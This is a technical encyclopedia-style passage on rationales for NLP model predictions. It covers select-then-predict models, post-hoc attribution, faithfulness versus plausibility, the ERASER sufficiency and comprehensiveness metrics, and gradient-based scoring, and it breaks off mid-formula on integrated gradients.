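# Extractive rationales and post-hoc explanations: when a model's own structure explains its predictions

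## What a rationale is and where it can come from

In machine learning, a rationale is a short text presented as the reason for a model's prediction. It may be copied from the model's input or newly written. Some models compute the prediction from the rationale, but more often a separate procedure produces the rationale after the model has predicted. People use rationales to check what a prediction is based on, such as whether a diagnosis follows from relevant symptoms, or to find out why a program made an error. A rationale that has little to do with how the model made its prediction will mislead them.

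Researchers often illustrate the idea with a beer review. Users of the website BeerAdvocate describe a beer in prose and rate its appearance, smell, palate and taste separately, from 0 to 5 stars. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained a model on these reviews and used one as their first example. Its writer gave the beer five stars for look and four for smell. Much of the text is about other qualities, including an aroma of caramel and doubts about whether the beer is "true to style". Lei and colleagues wrote that if the model predicts five stars for look, it should also pick out the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" as the rationale.

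A model that does this is a classifier, a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. (Lei and colleagues predicted the rating as a number between 0 and 1, but the definitions are simpler if each whole number of stars is a label.) The classifier outputs a probability for every label, say 0.90 for five stars, and its prediction is the label with the highest probability. The program contains a very large number of adjustable values. A training procedure runs it on reviews with known ratings and gradually changes those values to raise the probability of the correct label. Nobody writes the classifier's rules, and training produces no readable account of how it works.

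A computer can store the highlighted phrase as a mask, a list with a one for every selected word and a zero for every other word. For the stretch "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color with a relatively brilliant finish", the mask is 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0. An extractive rationale, or highlight, is a subset of the input that serves as an explanation. Lei and colleagues require the selection to be short and coherent, and to be enough on its own to reach nearly the same prediction as from the full text.

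Later researchers added that a highlight should contain all the evidence for the prediction, and not merely enough of it. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, illustrate this with a review that calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and then refuses to "waste any more words on it". The two-word insult is enough to predict a negative label. But the refusal is scornful too, so a highlight that leaves it out is incomplete. (Their survey covers 65 datasets of explanations. The beer reviews are not among them, because of the dataset's retraction.)

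A free-text rationale uses new words. For the beer, it might be "The reviewer likes the color and the clarity." It can also include facts that the input lacks. Wiegreffe and Marasović show a pair of sentences in which a race dog runs on a track and a race dog runs around his yard. The correct label is "contradiction", and the written explanation is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." A highlight could mark "track" and "yard", but not the fact that connects them, because that fact isn't in the input.

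### Form and origin are separate questions

A highlight doesn't necessarily show the part of a review that the model used, though readers easily assume it does. Two systems can highlight the same six words in a review, even if one selected the words first and predicted from them, while the other predicted first and then selected words to explain its prediction.

In the model of Lei and colleagues, one network, the selector, chooses the words, and a second network, the predictor, computes the rating from those words only. The explanation is built in because selecting the words is a step in computing the prediction. A post-hoc explanation starts from an ordinary classifier that reads the whole review and predicts, for example, five stars. A separate procedure then gives each word an attribution score, which measures how much it contributed, and the highest-scoring words become the highlight.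 DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) used several such scoring methods in *ERASER*. For a single fixed-length highlight, they proposed keeping as many words as people mark on average for the same task. Highlights now typically come from post-hoc techniques, which work on a model without retraining it, according to Sun (2026) in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. Researchers are still developing the built-in approach too. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) trains small select-then-predict models with the help of larger ones, and still presents the design as attractive because the selected words are guaranteed to be the ones behind the prediction.

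Free-text rationales divide the same way. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, collected written explanations for sentence pairs like the one about the dog and trained models in both orders. In ExplainThenPredict, one network writes an explanation and another predicts the label from that explanation alone. In PredictAndExplain, a classifier picks the label from the sentence pair, and a text generator then writes an explanation for that label. The better of two explain-first models got 81.71% of labels right, against 83.96% for PredictAndExplain. But when the researchers graded a sample of explanations by hand, they judged 64.27% correct for the explain-first model and 34.68% for PredictAndExplain. This comparison is not quite fair, since they had tuned PredictAndExplain for its labels and the explain-first model for its text.

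*Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (2019) compares the same two orders on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. It calls the process "reasoning" when the explanation comes first, and "rationalization" when a language model receives the predicted answer and writes a reason for it.

All four combinations therefore exist. Applied to the beer review, they look like this:

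| | Built-in: the prediction depends on the rationale | Post-hoc: the model predicts without the rationale |
|---|---|---|
| **Extractive: words copied from the input** | A selector picks "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", and a predictor computes five stars from that phrase alone, as in the model of Lei and colleagues | A classifier reads the whole review and predicts five stars; a scoring method then ranks the words, and the top six become the highlight, as in the tests by DeYoung and colleagues |
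| **Free-text: newly written words** | A network writes "The reviewer likes the color", and another predicts five stars from that sentence alone, as in ExplainThenPredict by Camburu and colleagues | A classifier predicts five stars; a language model receives the review and the rating and writes a reason, as in the "rationalization" of *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* |

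Papers differ on where to draw the line between the columns. *Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning* (2020) reserves "post-hoc" for explainers that are completely independent of the predictor. If the two train together, it counts the rationale as intrinsic to the model, even when the prediction comes first. A stricter test counts an explanation as post-hoc if removing it would leave the prediction unchanged. PredictAndExplain is post-hoc by this test because deleting its text generator doesn't change the label, although joint training may have shaped the network that the generator and the label predictor share. The highlighting system in *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) is also post-hoc by this test. Its classifier and word scorer train together, but the classifier reads the full text and predicts a label before the scorer produces the rationale.

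Chatbot-style language models make the forms look even more alike. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) asked such models to list the input words behind a label. The list looks like a highlight, but the model generates it like any other text, and no selector restricted which parts of the input the model could use for the prediction. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) includes a prompt for an answer with one to three sentences of explanation, which is the free-text version of such a generated rationale.

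### What it means for an explanation to come from the model

Developers sometimes defend an explanation on the ground that it comes from the model itself. That can mean quite different things.

In the strongest sense, the model must use the explanation to make its prediction. In a select-then-predict model, the predictor receives only the highlight, so a different highlight gives it a different input. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call this property "nativeness", meaning that the things the explanation refers to are part of the computation that produces the output. But the highlight doesn't show why the selector, which has read the whole review, chose those six words.

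A weaker meaning is that someone took the explanation from numbers inside the model. The best-known of these are attention weights, which many networks use to control how much each word counts at a given step. Researchers also train small classifiers, known as probes, to find out what information a network's internal numbers contain. A probe might be able to tell from the beer model's internal numbers whether a review mentions caramel, but the look rating need not depend on that information. Madsen and colleagues point out that a probe can be perfectly accurate even if the model ignores the feature entirely.

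Finally, the explanation may come from an experiment on the model. For example, someone deletes "pleasant", runs the classifier again and finds that the probability of five stars has dropped. LIME, a widely used post-hoc method, does this many times with altered versions of the text and fits a simple model to the outputs. Such experiments provide information about the model, but they were not part of the original prediction, and how reliable their findings are depends on the quality of the experiment. Madsen and colleagues accept that methods of this kind can succeed in principle, but object that ordinary training does nothing to ensure it. They have a stake in the comparison because they work at Guide Labs, a company that trains models with built-in explanations, but the distinction between information that is present and information that the model uses holds regardless.

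DeYoung and colleagues regard select-then-predict models as inherently faithful, since their construction shows which words the predictor used, and they ran no faithfulness tests on them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) object to this approach in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. "Inherent interpretability is a claim until proven otherwise," they write, and they want built-in explanations to face the same tests as post-hoc ones. The objection seems right as far as it goes, because knowing which words went into the predictor doesn't tell us what it did with them.

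### Faithfulness and plausibility

In the same paper, Jacovi and Goldberg set out the two terms that most of the later debate relies on. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either one without the other.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose the beer classifier has learned to give five stars for look to any long review. A text generator trained on human explanations reads the review and writes that the reviewer admired the color. The sentence is convincing but wrong about why the classifier gave five stars. Jacovi and Goldberg use this kind of add-on generator as their example of an explanation with no guarantee of faithfulness. There is some evidence that this is a problem in practice. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021)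 notes that in the experiments on everyday knowledge, the written explanations were nearly the same whether or not the language model had received the answer it was supposed to explain. That answer was the language model's only connection to the classifier, so there is little reason to think that its explanations reflected the classifier's reasons.

The opposite case, a faithful explanation that readers would find unconvincing, is less familiar. Camburu and colleagues cite a classifier that distinguished documents about Christianity from documents about atheism with 94% accuracy, partly by relying on header words such as "Posting" and "Re". Highlighting "Posting" would be faithful and would tell a developer what they need to know, but no reader would accept it as a reason to call a document atheist. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a more extreme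 possibility, in a system where one network describes a model's internal state in words and another reconstructs the state from those words. The text might allow perfect reconstruction and still be a code that nobody can read.

Whether the prediction is correct is separate from both. A model can be wrong and still have a faithful explanation, which then shows how it went wrong. According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), the danger is an explanation that convinces without being faithful. The paper cites studies in which people found language models' explanations persuasive even when the prediction was wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects how the model reached it. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) proposes that a model that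 gives a fluent, sensible reason should be credited with writing rationales, but not with identifying where the decision came from.

It also follows that human judgments can't measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation wouldn't need it. An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical example is a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because a sensible-looking highlight would signal a correct answer, but none of the highlights would reflect the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation can be perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, so they call for measures of how faithful an explanation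 is.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The two most common measures of degree come from ERASER, a benchmark (a shared collection of test data) presented in a paper of the same name by DeYoung and colleagues. Its seven datasets include movie reviews, fact-checking claims and reports of medical trials, in which people have marked the supporting words or sentences. The two measures test a model by deleting text from its input and don't use the human marks.

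Write x for the full text, r for the rationale and y for the label that the model predicted from the full text. Then p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to y when it reads x, and the definitions are:

sufficiency = p(y|x) − p(y|r)

comprehensiveness = p(y|x) − p(y|x without r)

Suppose the beer classifier gives five stars a probability of 0.90 on the full review, 0.85 on the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" alone, and 0.35 on the review with that phrase removed. Sufficiency is then 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. The name "sufficiency" can mislead, because a low value is good. It means that the phrase alone gives nearly as high a probability as the whole review. For comprehensiveness, a high value is good, because it means that removing the phrase weakens the prediction a great deal. Either number can be negative. A negative comprehensiveness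 means that the model became more confident when the phrase was removed, which DeYoung and colleagues call counterintuitive if those words really were the reason for the prediction.

Actual scores tend to be less clear-cut. On movie reviews, DeYoung and colleagues averaged the measures over highlights of different lengths, from the top 1% of words to the top half. Words that LIME ranked highest scored 0.187 for comprehensiveness and 0.093 for sufficiency. Randomly ranked words scored 0.058 and 0.330, so LIME did better than random ranking on both measures. Gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in the numbers that represent a word, did slightly worse than LIME, at 0.142 and 0.112. But they agreed better with the words that people had marked, scoring 0.385 against LIME's 0.280 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. On this dataset, then, gradients produced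 more plausible highlights than LIME but less faithful ones by ERASER's measures.

The two formulas can also rank highlights differently. Suppose someone highlights "relatively brilliant finish" instead of the color. Given only that phrase, the classifier assigns five stars a probability of 0.89, because the complaint about carbonation is gone. With the phrase cut out, the probability falls only to 0.70, because the praise for the color remains. Sufficiency is 0.01 and comprehensiveness is 0.20, so the new highlight scores better than the old one on sufficiency but much worse on comprehensiveness.

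Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such reversals are a general feature of these measures. They argue that neither formula is the true one, because a highlight can mean either that the prediction depends on these words or that these words are enough to support it, and "be faithful" is ambiguous between the two. They think the choice has to depend on the explanation's purpose, such as meeting the American legal requirement that lenders give the main reasons for refusing credit.

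Both formulas also share a weakness. They require running the model on a text with some or most of its words removed, which may be unlike anything in the training data (an out-of-distribution input). Some of the change in probability may therefore come from the text being unusual rather than from the loss of those particular words.

### Where the word "rationale" comes from

The idea of deleting highlighted words predates ERASER and goes back to the work that brought the word "rationale" into this field. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) wanted to get more information from the people who label training data. Besides marking a movie review as positive or negative, an annotator would highlight the passages that justified the label. For a positive review, the guidelines asked for "words and phrases that would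 tell someone to see the movie", and one sample passage was "the romance was enchanting". One annotator marked an average of between eight and nine passages per review across 1,800 reviews.

Zaidan and colleagues then made copies of each review with one highlighted passage deleted, and trained a classifier to be less confident about the copy than about the original. With the largest training set, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. ERASER's comprehensiveness metric instead tests whether deleting the rationale lowers an already trained model's confidence.

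In 2007, a rationale was a person's reason for a person's judgment. But the highlighted words alone did not show how the annotator had weighed them. In a smaller study within the same paper, two annotators partly highlighted the same four passages, including one that praised a film "even with its numerous flaws", and drew opposite conclusions from them.

In 2016, Lei and colleagues kept the word "rationale" but used it for whatever their model's selector picked out, with no human highlights in training. Jacovi and Goldberg argue against the term for this reason in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2021). They say "rationalization" attributes a human intention to the selection of words that the model need not have. An annotator marks a phrase to justify a verdict, but a selector marks it because training has favored selections that lead to good predictions.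 A reader who confuses the two may credit the model with reasoning it never followed. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer "highlight", which only describes what is on the page. Wiegreffe and Marasović adopted that word, as did Sun, while fact-checking researchers often say "evidence". Work on select-then-predict models still uses "rationale".

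## Models that predict only from the words they select

The selector in Lei and colleagues' beer-review model learns which words to pass to the predictor without training on human highlights. Its main training signal is how well the predictor performs with those words.

### The selector and the predictor

To produce a highlight, the selector gives each word a probability of selection, and the program then draws a mask at random using those probabilities. The probability of drawing mask z for review x is p(z|x). In the simpler of two versions that Lei and colleagues tried, the program draws each word independently, so p(z|x) is the product of the probabilities for the single words. If "ruby" has a probability of 0.9, "red-amber" 0.8 and "aroma" 0.1, the chance of selecting the first two and leaving out the third is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648.

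These probabilities already depend on context, because the selector reads the review forwards and backwards before assigning them. But the draws are independent, so drawing "ruby" doesn't affect whether "red-amber" is drawn. The second version goes through the review from left to right and takes earlier draws into account, which makes it easier to complete a phrase or avoid selecting the same word twice.

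The predictor reads the selected words and outputs a number between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for five stars. The error is the squared difference between this output and the reviewer's rating on the same scale. If "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" leads to an output of 0.9 and the reviewer gave five stars, the error is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. During training, a selection therefore counts as sufficient if it leads to the correct rating, and the formula doesn't compare the output with a prediction from the full text.

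### The cost of selecting words

If only the squared error counted, the selector could simply select everything. Lei and colleagues therefore add a penalty:

penalty = λ1 · (number of selected words) + λ2 · (number of switches between selected and unselected)

The first term favors short highlights. The second favors unbroken phrases, since each separate phrase in the middle of a text adds two switches, one at its start and one at its end. The researchers choose the fixed weights λ1 and λ2.

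For a text of ten words, with λ1 = 0.1 and λ2 = 0.05, the mask 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 selects three adjacent words and switches between 0 and 1 twice, so its penalty is 3 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.4. The mask 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 also selects three words but switches six times, so its penalty is 3 × 0.1 + 6 × 0.05 = 0.6. The scattered selection has a lower total loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.2.

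The real weights were much smaller. For the beer reviews, λ1 was between 0.0002 and 0.0004, and λ2 was twice λ1. With λ1 at 0.0003, selecting 20 words in two phrases adds a penalty of 0.0084 to the loss. A similar network that read whole reviews had an average squared error of 0.0087, so the two parts of the loss, penalty and prediction error, were of similar size.

The total cost of a mask is its squared error plus its penalty. Because the program draws masks at random, training minimizes the expected cost, which is the average over all possible masks, weighted by their probabilities:

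expected cost = sum over all z of p(z|x) · cost(z, x, y)

Here y is the reviewer's rating. This sum has too many terms to compute directly, because the average review has about 145 words and therefore 2¹⁴⁵ possible masks, a 44-digit number.

### Why choosing words blocks ordinary gradients

Neural networks normally learn from gradients. The training program calculates how a tiny increase in each adjustable value would affect each step of the computation and, in the end, the loss. It then moves each value in the direction that lowers the loss.

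This works as usual for the predictor, because its output changes smoothly with its adjustable values. But the selector affects the loss only through the draw, which doesn't change smoothly with the selection probabilities. Suppose "pleasant" has a selection probability of 0.6 and the program has drawn a 1 for it. If the probability were 0.6001 instead, the mask would still contain a 1 and the loss would be the same. The calculation therefore gives an effect of zero, which can't be used to decide whether to raise or lower the probability.

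Lei and colleagues solve this with a piece of algebra. A single draw doesn't respond to tiny changes, but the probabilities do, and so does the expected cost. Write θ for the selector's adjustable values. Once a mask is given, its cost no longer depends on θ, so the gradient of the expected cost is

sum over all z of cost(z, x, y) · ∂p(z|x)/∂θ

The derivative of a logarithm is ∂log p/∂θ = (∂p/∂θ)/p, which means that p · ∂log p/∂θ can take the place of ∂p/∂θ:

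sum over all z of p(z|x) · cost(z, x, y) · ∂log p(z|x)/∂θ

This is again an average weighted by the probabilities of the masks, so a program can estimate it by sampling. It draws a few masks, runs the predictor on each, multiplies each loss by ∂log p(z|x)/∂θ and takes the mean. Statisticians call that derivative the score, so the estimate is called a score-function gradient. Later papers usually call the method REINFORCE.

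An example with one word shows that the method works and why it is troublesome. Suppose the model selects "pleasant" with probability 0.6, and the loss is 0.1 when the word is selected and 0.5 when it is left out. As the probability rises, the expected loss changes at a rate of 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. A draw that selects the word estimates this rate as 0.1 × 1/0.6, or about 0.17, and a draw that leaves it out gives 0.5 × (−1/0.4) = −1.25. Weighted by 0.6 and 0.4, these estimates average exactly −0.4. But no single draw gives −0.4, and on average six draws out of ten give an estimate with the wrong sign.

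In practice, this noise makes results vary from one training run to the next. Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, rebuilt the method with BERT, a widely used pretrained language network, and trained it five times with different random starting points. On sentences from movie reviews, the macro F1 of one version ranged from 0.47, which is nearly useless, to 0.84. Macro F1 accounts for both missed and false labels and averages over the labels, with 1 being perfect.

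### The beer-review test

Lei and colleagues used 994 reviews to test whether the selector had learned to choose sensible words. People had labeled each sentence in these reviews with the aspects it describes, such as appearance or smell. Lei and colleagues measured precision, the percentage of selected words that come from sentences about the right aspect.

They compared two other ways of choosing words. The first, a linear model, learns a weight for every word and pair of words and picks those with the highest weights. The second picks the words with the highest attention weights in a neural network. All methods selected about the same amount of text, 13% or 14% of the words for appearance and 7% for each of the other two aspects.

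| Precision (%) | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Selector, independent draws | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| Selector, draws that depend on earlier ones | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

The gap between 96.3% and 80.6% for appearance is large, and the selector had never seen a sentence label. However, the test is lenient. Any word in the right sentence counts as correct, even "a" or "with", and there is no penalty for leaving out other relevant sentences. The choice of training data may also have helped. Across the full dataset, ratings for different aspects were strongly correlated. For example, people who like how a beer looks tend to like its taste too. Lei and colleagues thought this could confuse the model, so they trained it on 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect in which the correlation was weaker.

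The labels mark the sentences that a human reader connects with appearance, so high precision is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness. *Learn from A Rationalist* argues against treating agreement with people as an objective measure, because biased training data might teach a model to predict cancer from the name of the hospital on a radiology report. An accurate highlight would then show that name. The paper proposes judging selectors by how well the predictor does with a limited amount of text.

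Lei and colleagues also ran a test of that sort on AskUbuntu, a forum where users point out questions that duplicate earlier ones. They trained a network to find the duplicates and measured how high it ranked the true matches. The network scored 53.0 when it read the full body of each question and 54.6 when it read only the words that a selector kept, about 12% of the total. The selected words were therefore sufficient for this task, although the question titles alone gave a better score, 60.0. Some of the selected words were error messages, which rarely appear in titles but are very useful for recognizing that two questions describe the same problem.

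### Later versions of the design

Researchers soon began to change how the two networks learn. In *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) tried to eliminate the noisy gradient estimates by allowing mask values between 0 and 1 while keeping exact zeros and ones common.

For each word, the selector outputs two numbers, a and b. The program draws a random number u between 0 and 1, and a formula with a and b turns u into another number k in the same range. The program then stretches the range by computing t = −0.1 + 1.2k. The word's mask value is t, except that values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1. A k of 0.05 therefore gives a mask value of 0, a k of 0.95 gives 1, and a k of 0.5 gives 0.5. With a and b both at 0.5, about 16% of draws give exactly 0 and 21% give exactly 1. All the randomness is in u, which the selector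 doesn't influence. For a given u, a mask value between 0 and 1 changes smoothly with a and b, so ordinary gradients can pass through it.

This method also made it easier to control the length of a highlight. In the original design, researchers had to try different values of λ1 until the highlights were the right length. Bastings and colleagues could calculate the expected number of selected words from a and b, so they set a target percentage and let the training program adjust the weights to reach it. With the same amounts of text as in the original beer test, precision rose to 98.1% for appearance, 96.8% for smell and 89.8% for palate. The drawback is that a word can be partly selected. If an in-between value is the most likely outcome for a word, the finished model uses such a value, and a highlight that only marks the word doesn't show how much of it the predictor received.

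Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, also addressed length, but selected whole sentences instead of words. They objected that penalizing every selected item favors short highlights even when accuracy suffers. Their method uses the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing data while keeping what is needed to predict something else. The researchers choose a target share π, and the selector receives a penalty when a sentence's selection probability moves away from π in either direction. With π = 0.2, the penalty before weighting is 0 for a sentence with a selection probability of 0.2, 1.15 for one with 0.9 and 0.18 for one with 0.01. The selector can therefore give some sentences probabilities far from π if this improves prediction enough to outweigh the penalty, but it isn't rewarded for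 selecting as little as possible.

On a set of yes/no questions about passages, the new method selected 22% of sentences on average, close to the target π of 0.20. A model trained with the older kind of penalty, modified to stop once the highlight was short enough, selected only 4%. On full movie reviews, the new method scored 84.0, the model with the modified penalty 81.8, and a model that read everything 91.0. When Paranjape and colleagues gave the selector human highlights for a quarter of the training examples, the new method nearly matched the model that read everything on fact-checking (88.8 against 89.5) and reading comprehension (66.4 against 66.8), but not on movie reviews, where it scored 85.4.

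### Training the two networks separately

Jain and colleagues avoided the problem of joint training with a method called FRESH, in which no gradient has to pass through the selection. First, they train an ordinary classifier on full texts. Then they compute attribution scores for the words in each text, using gradients or attention weights, and keep either the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring unbroken stretch. Finally, they train a new predictor from scratch on the shortened texts.

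FRESH thus uses a post-hoc method to build a select-then-predict model. The attribution scores don't need to be faithful to the first classifier, because that classifier doesn't make the final prediction. The highlight explains only the second network. If the scores are poor, the second network receives poor text and becomes less accurate, but it still can't use any words outside the highlight.

Jain and colleagues compared FRESH with their BERT version of the joint method on five datasets. The figures are average macro F1 scores, for the better variant of each method:

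| Dataset and share of text kept | Full text | Joint training | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from movie reviews, 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| News topics, 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Reports of medical trials, 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Full movie reviews, 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Reading comprehension, 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

FRESH came close to the full-text model on three or four of these and beat joint training on all but the news topics. Bastings and colleagues' method did worse than FRESH throughout, despite its surprising contrast with earlier success on beer reviews. Jain and colleagues suggest that replacing unselected words with zeros may disturb networks like BERT. They also found that both jointly trained methods tended to select either the whole text or nothing, so they had to force the highlights to the right length before testing.

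They then asked people to do the predictor's job. For 100 movie reviews and 100 reading-comprehension questions, three crowdworkers per item saw only the highlight, chose a label, and rated their confidence and the text's readability. The crowdworkers labeled 92% of the movie reviews correctly from unbroken FRESH highlights, compared with 88% for joint training and 99% for highlights made by people. They still got 84% right from a random unbroken stretch of the same length, because almost any third of a movie review reveals the verdict. On reading comprehension, unbroken FRESH highlights led to 69% correct labels and random stretches to 65%, a difference of four questions. People can therefore read FRESH highlights and often label texts correctly from them, but the study is weak evidence that the method finds the important passages. The clearest finding is that people prefer unbroken text.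 For movie reviews, they rated random stretches 3.80 out of 5 for readability and randomly scattered words 2.07.

In *Explain and Predict, and then Predict Again*, Zhang, Rudra and Anand (2021) also trained the final predictor separately, but they trained the selector on human highlights. The selector learns to mark the words that people marked and to predict the label at the same time. A second network then learns to predict from the selector's marked words alone. They report gains over earlier methods of up to 7% in task performance and up to 20% in agreement with human highlights. The drawback is that people must produce the highlights first, which Lei and colleagues had set out to avoid.

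### What current work keeps

The distributions and penalties of 2019 and 2020 are now mostly of historical interest, but the basic design is still in use. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) describes a selector and a predictor that train together, with penalties for long or broken-up highlights, as the standard framework, and credits it to Lei and colleagues. The main change is in how gradients pass through the selection step. According to *Learn from A Rationalist*, Gumbel-Softmax has become a standard component. It adds random noise to the selector's scores and turns them into values between 0 and 1, which a "temperature" setting gradually pushes toward 0 or 1 during training. In the variant that the paper uses, the predictor receives values rounded to exactly 0 or 1, and the gradient calculation ignores the rounding. This makes the gradient inexact, but it works well enough in practice.

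*Learn from A Rationalist* also gives an idea of how much the design reduces accuracy today. On movie reviews, a BERT model got 91.4% right with the full text and 91.2% with about 10% of it. Accuracy fell more on images. When the selector could keep only 15% of a picture's patches, a large network's accuracy on a ten-way classification task fell from 98.4% to 96.4%, and a very small network's fell from 96.8% to 79.7%. The paper attributes this to the selector needing a good predictor to learn from while the predictor needs good selections. Training the small network to imitate a large one's selections and predictions raised its accuracy to 93.6%.

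*Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025), however, describes experiments in which these frameworks chose poor rationales when researchers built them on pretrained language models. Even an accurate model can choose poor rationales, because the design guarantees only that the model predicts from the words it selects.

### What the guarantee covers

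In a select-then-predict model, the predictor receives only the selected words, so changing an unselected word cannot change the prediction unless it changes the selection. If the model selects only "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" from a review, the predictor computes the same rating whether the rest mentions caramel or vinegar. The model's construction guarantees this, so no experiment is needed to confirm it. Post-hoc highlights of an ordinary classifier carry no such guarantee, because the classifier takes the whole text as input.

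This guarantee holds only if the mask stays the same, so it applies to the predictor but not to the whole system. The selector reads the entire review, so replacing "caramel" with "vinegar" might lead it to select different words, which could change the rating.

Whether a model predicts only from the words it selects also depends on the implementation. Networks like BERT mix information between words, so after a few steps the numbers that represent "color" may contain information about any other word in the review. Masking words after this mixing would hide very little. *Learn from A Rationalist* therefore sets the unselected words to zero before the predictor starts to mix them, and Paranjape and colleagues apply the mask in every layer of the predictor. In question-answering tasks, however, Paranjape and colleagues select words only from the passage, as do Jain and colleagues, so the predictor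 always sees the full question. A predictor may also learn where the unselected words were. Zhang and colleagues replace each of them with a full stop to preserve the structure of the text, which leaves the length and position of every gap visible.

We can tell from this design which words the predictor could have used, but not which ones it did use. *Learn from A Rationalist* therefore goes too far in describing the selected features as "actually the features used for the prediction". If the predictor learned to look only at "pleasant" and ignore the other five words of the highlight, the mask would be the same.

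The selector's choice also remains unexplained. Jain and colleagues concede that their approach "cannot readily say why this specific rationale was selected in the first place". The selector is a neural network as opaque as an ordinary classifier, and it could even work out the answer itself and pass it on through its choice of words, a problem known as encoding.

A predictor's high accuracy doesn't prove that the selector has found the words that a sensible judgment would rest on. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) reports an experiment in which the selector had no incentive to help the predictor and its selections amounted to noise. The predictor still learned to reach very high accuracy from them.

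### Designs that give up the guarantee

Some researchers have decided that the guarantee isn't worth its drawbacks. In UNIREX, Chan and colleagues let the classifier read the full text and train it so that its highlights do well on the usual measures. The training loss includes the classification error and terms for sufficiency, comprehensiveness and disagreement with human highlights. In the basic version, the sufficiency and comprehensiveness terms adjust the classifier but not the network that scores the words, so the classifier learns to behave as the highlight suggests.

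The best version of UNIREX beat the strongest earlier method by 32.9% on a combined score for faithfulness, plausibility and task performance, averaged over five datasets. Select-then-predict models in the same comparison did well on faithfulness but poorly on the task. The combined score favors UNIREX somewhat, since Chan and colleagues measured faithfulness with the same two quantities they had used in training. Their results show that one model can do reasonably well on all three counts, but not that the unhighlighted words had no influence, because the classifier also received them as input.

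Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, make a similar choice and argue for it more fully. They list six problems with the design of Lei and colleagues: noisy gradients, a single highlight even for texts with several labels, two networks that can reinforce each other's errors, selectors that determine the predicted label, highlights that don't resemble human ones, and lower accuracy. Their own model is a single network that reads the full text and outputs both a label and a separate highlight for each possible label. Training adjusts the highlights so that the network still predicts the label from the highlighted words but not from the rest. The network learns to classify only from full texts, not from these shortened ones, so the highlights have to fit that classifier.

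Brinner and Zarrieß want rationales that explain a prediction "instead of dictating it". Lei and colleagues specifically intended the rationale to determine the prediction, so that the other words could not influence it. Models like Brinner and Zarrieß's avoid the accuracy loss that comes from hiding text, but experiments are needed to test whether their highlights are faithful.

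## Highlights computed after the prediction

An ordinary classifier reads the whole text, so a post-hoc method has to estimate how much each word contributed to the prediction. Most methods for computing these attribution scores use gradients, local surrogate models or Shapley values.

A two-word review, "not good", is enough to show how they differ. Suppose a classifier outputs the following probabilities that a review is negative, where a blank stands for a neutral filler:

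| Text | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| not good | 0.9 |
| not ___ | 0.6 |
| ___ good | 0.1 |
| ___ ___ | 0.5 |

The two words interact. By itself, "good" makes a negative label much less likely, but after "not" it makes the label more likely.

### Three ways to score the words

The gradient method combines the output's responses to tiny changes in a word's numbers into one score for the word. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose instead that each word can be present to any degree between 0 (blank) and 1 (fully there). With n for "not" and g for "good", the simplest smooth formula that fits the table is

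p = 0.5 + 0.1n − 0.4g + 0.7ng

When both words are fully present, p rises with n at a rate of 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 and with g at a rate of −0.4 + 0.7 = 0.3. These rates are the gradient scores for the two words.

A gradient can be close to zero for an important word if the output has already leveled off. Integrated gradients, a popular refinement, therefore average the gradient along a straight line from a neutral input, the baseline, to the real one:

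score of input i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · average of ∂f/∂xᵢ between b and x

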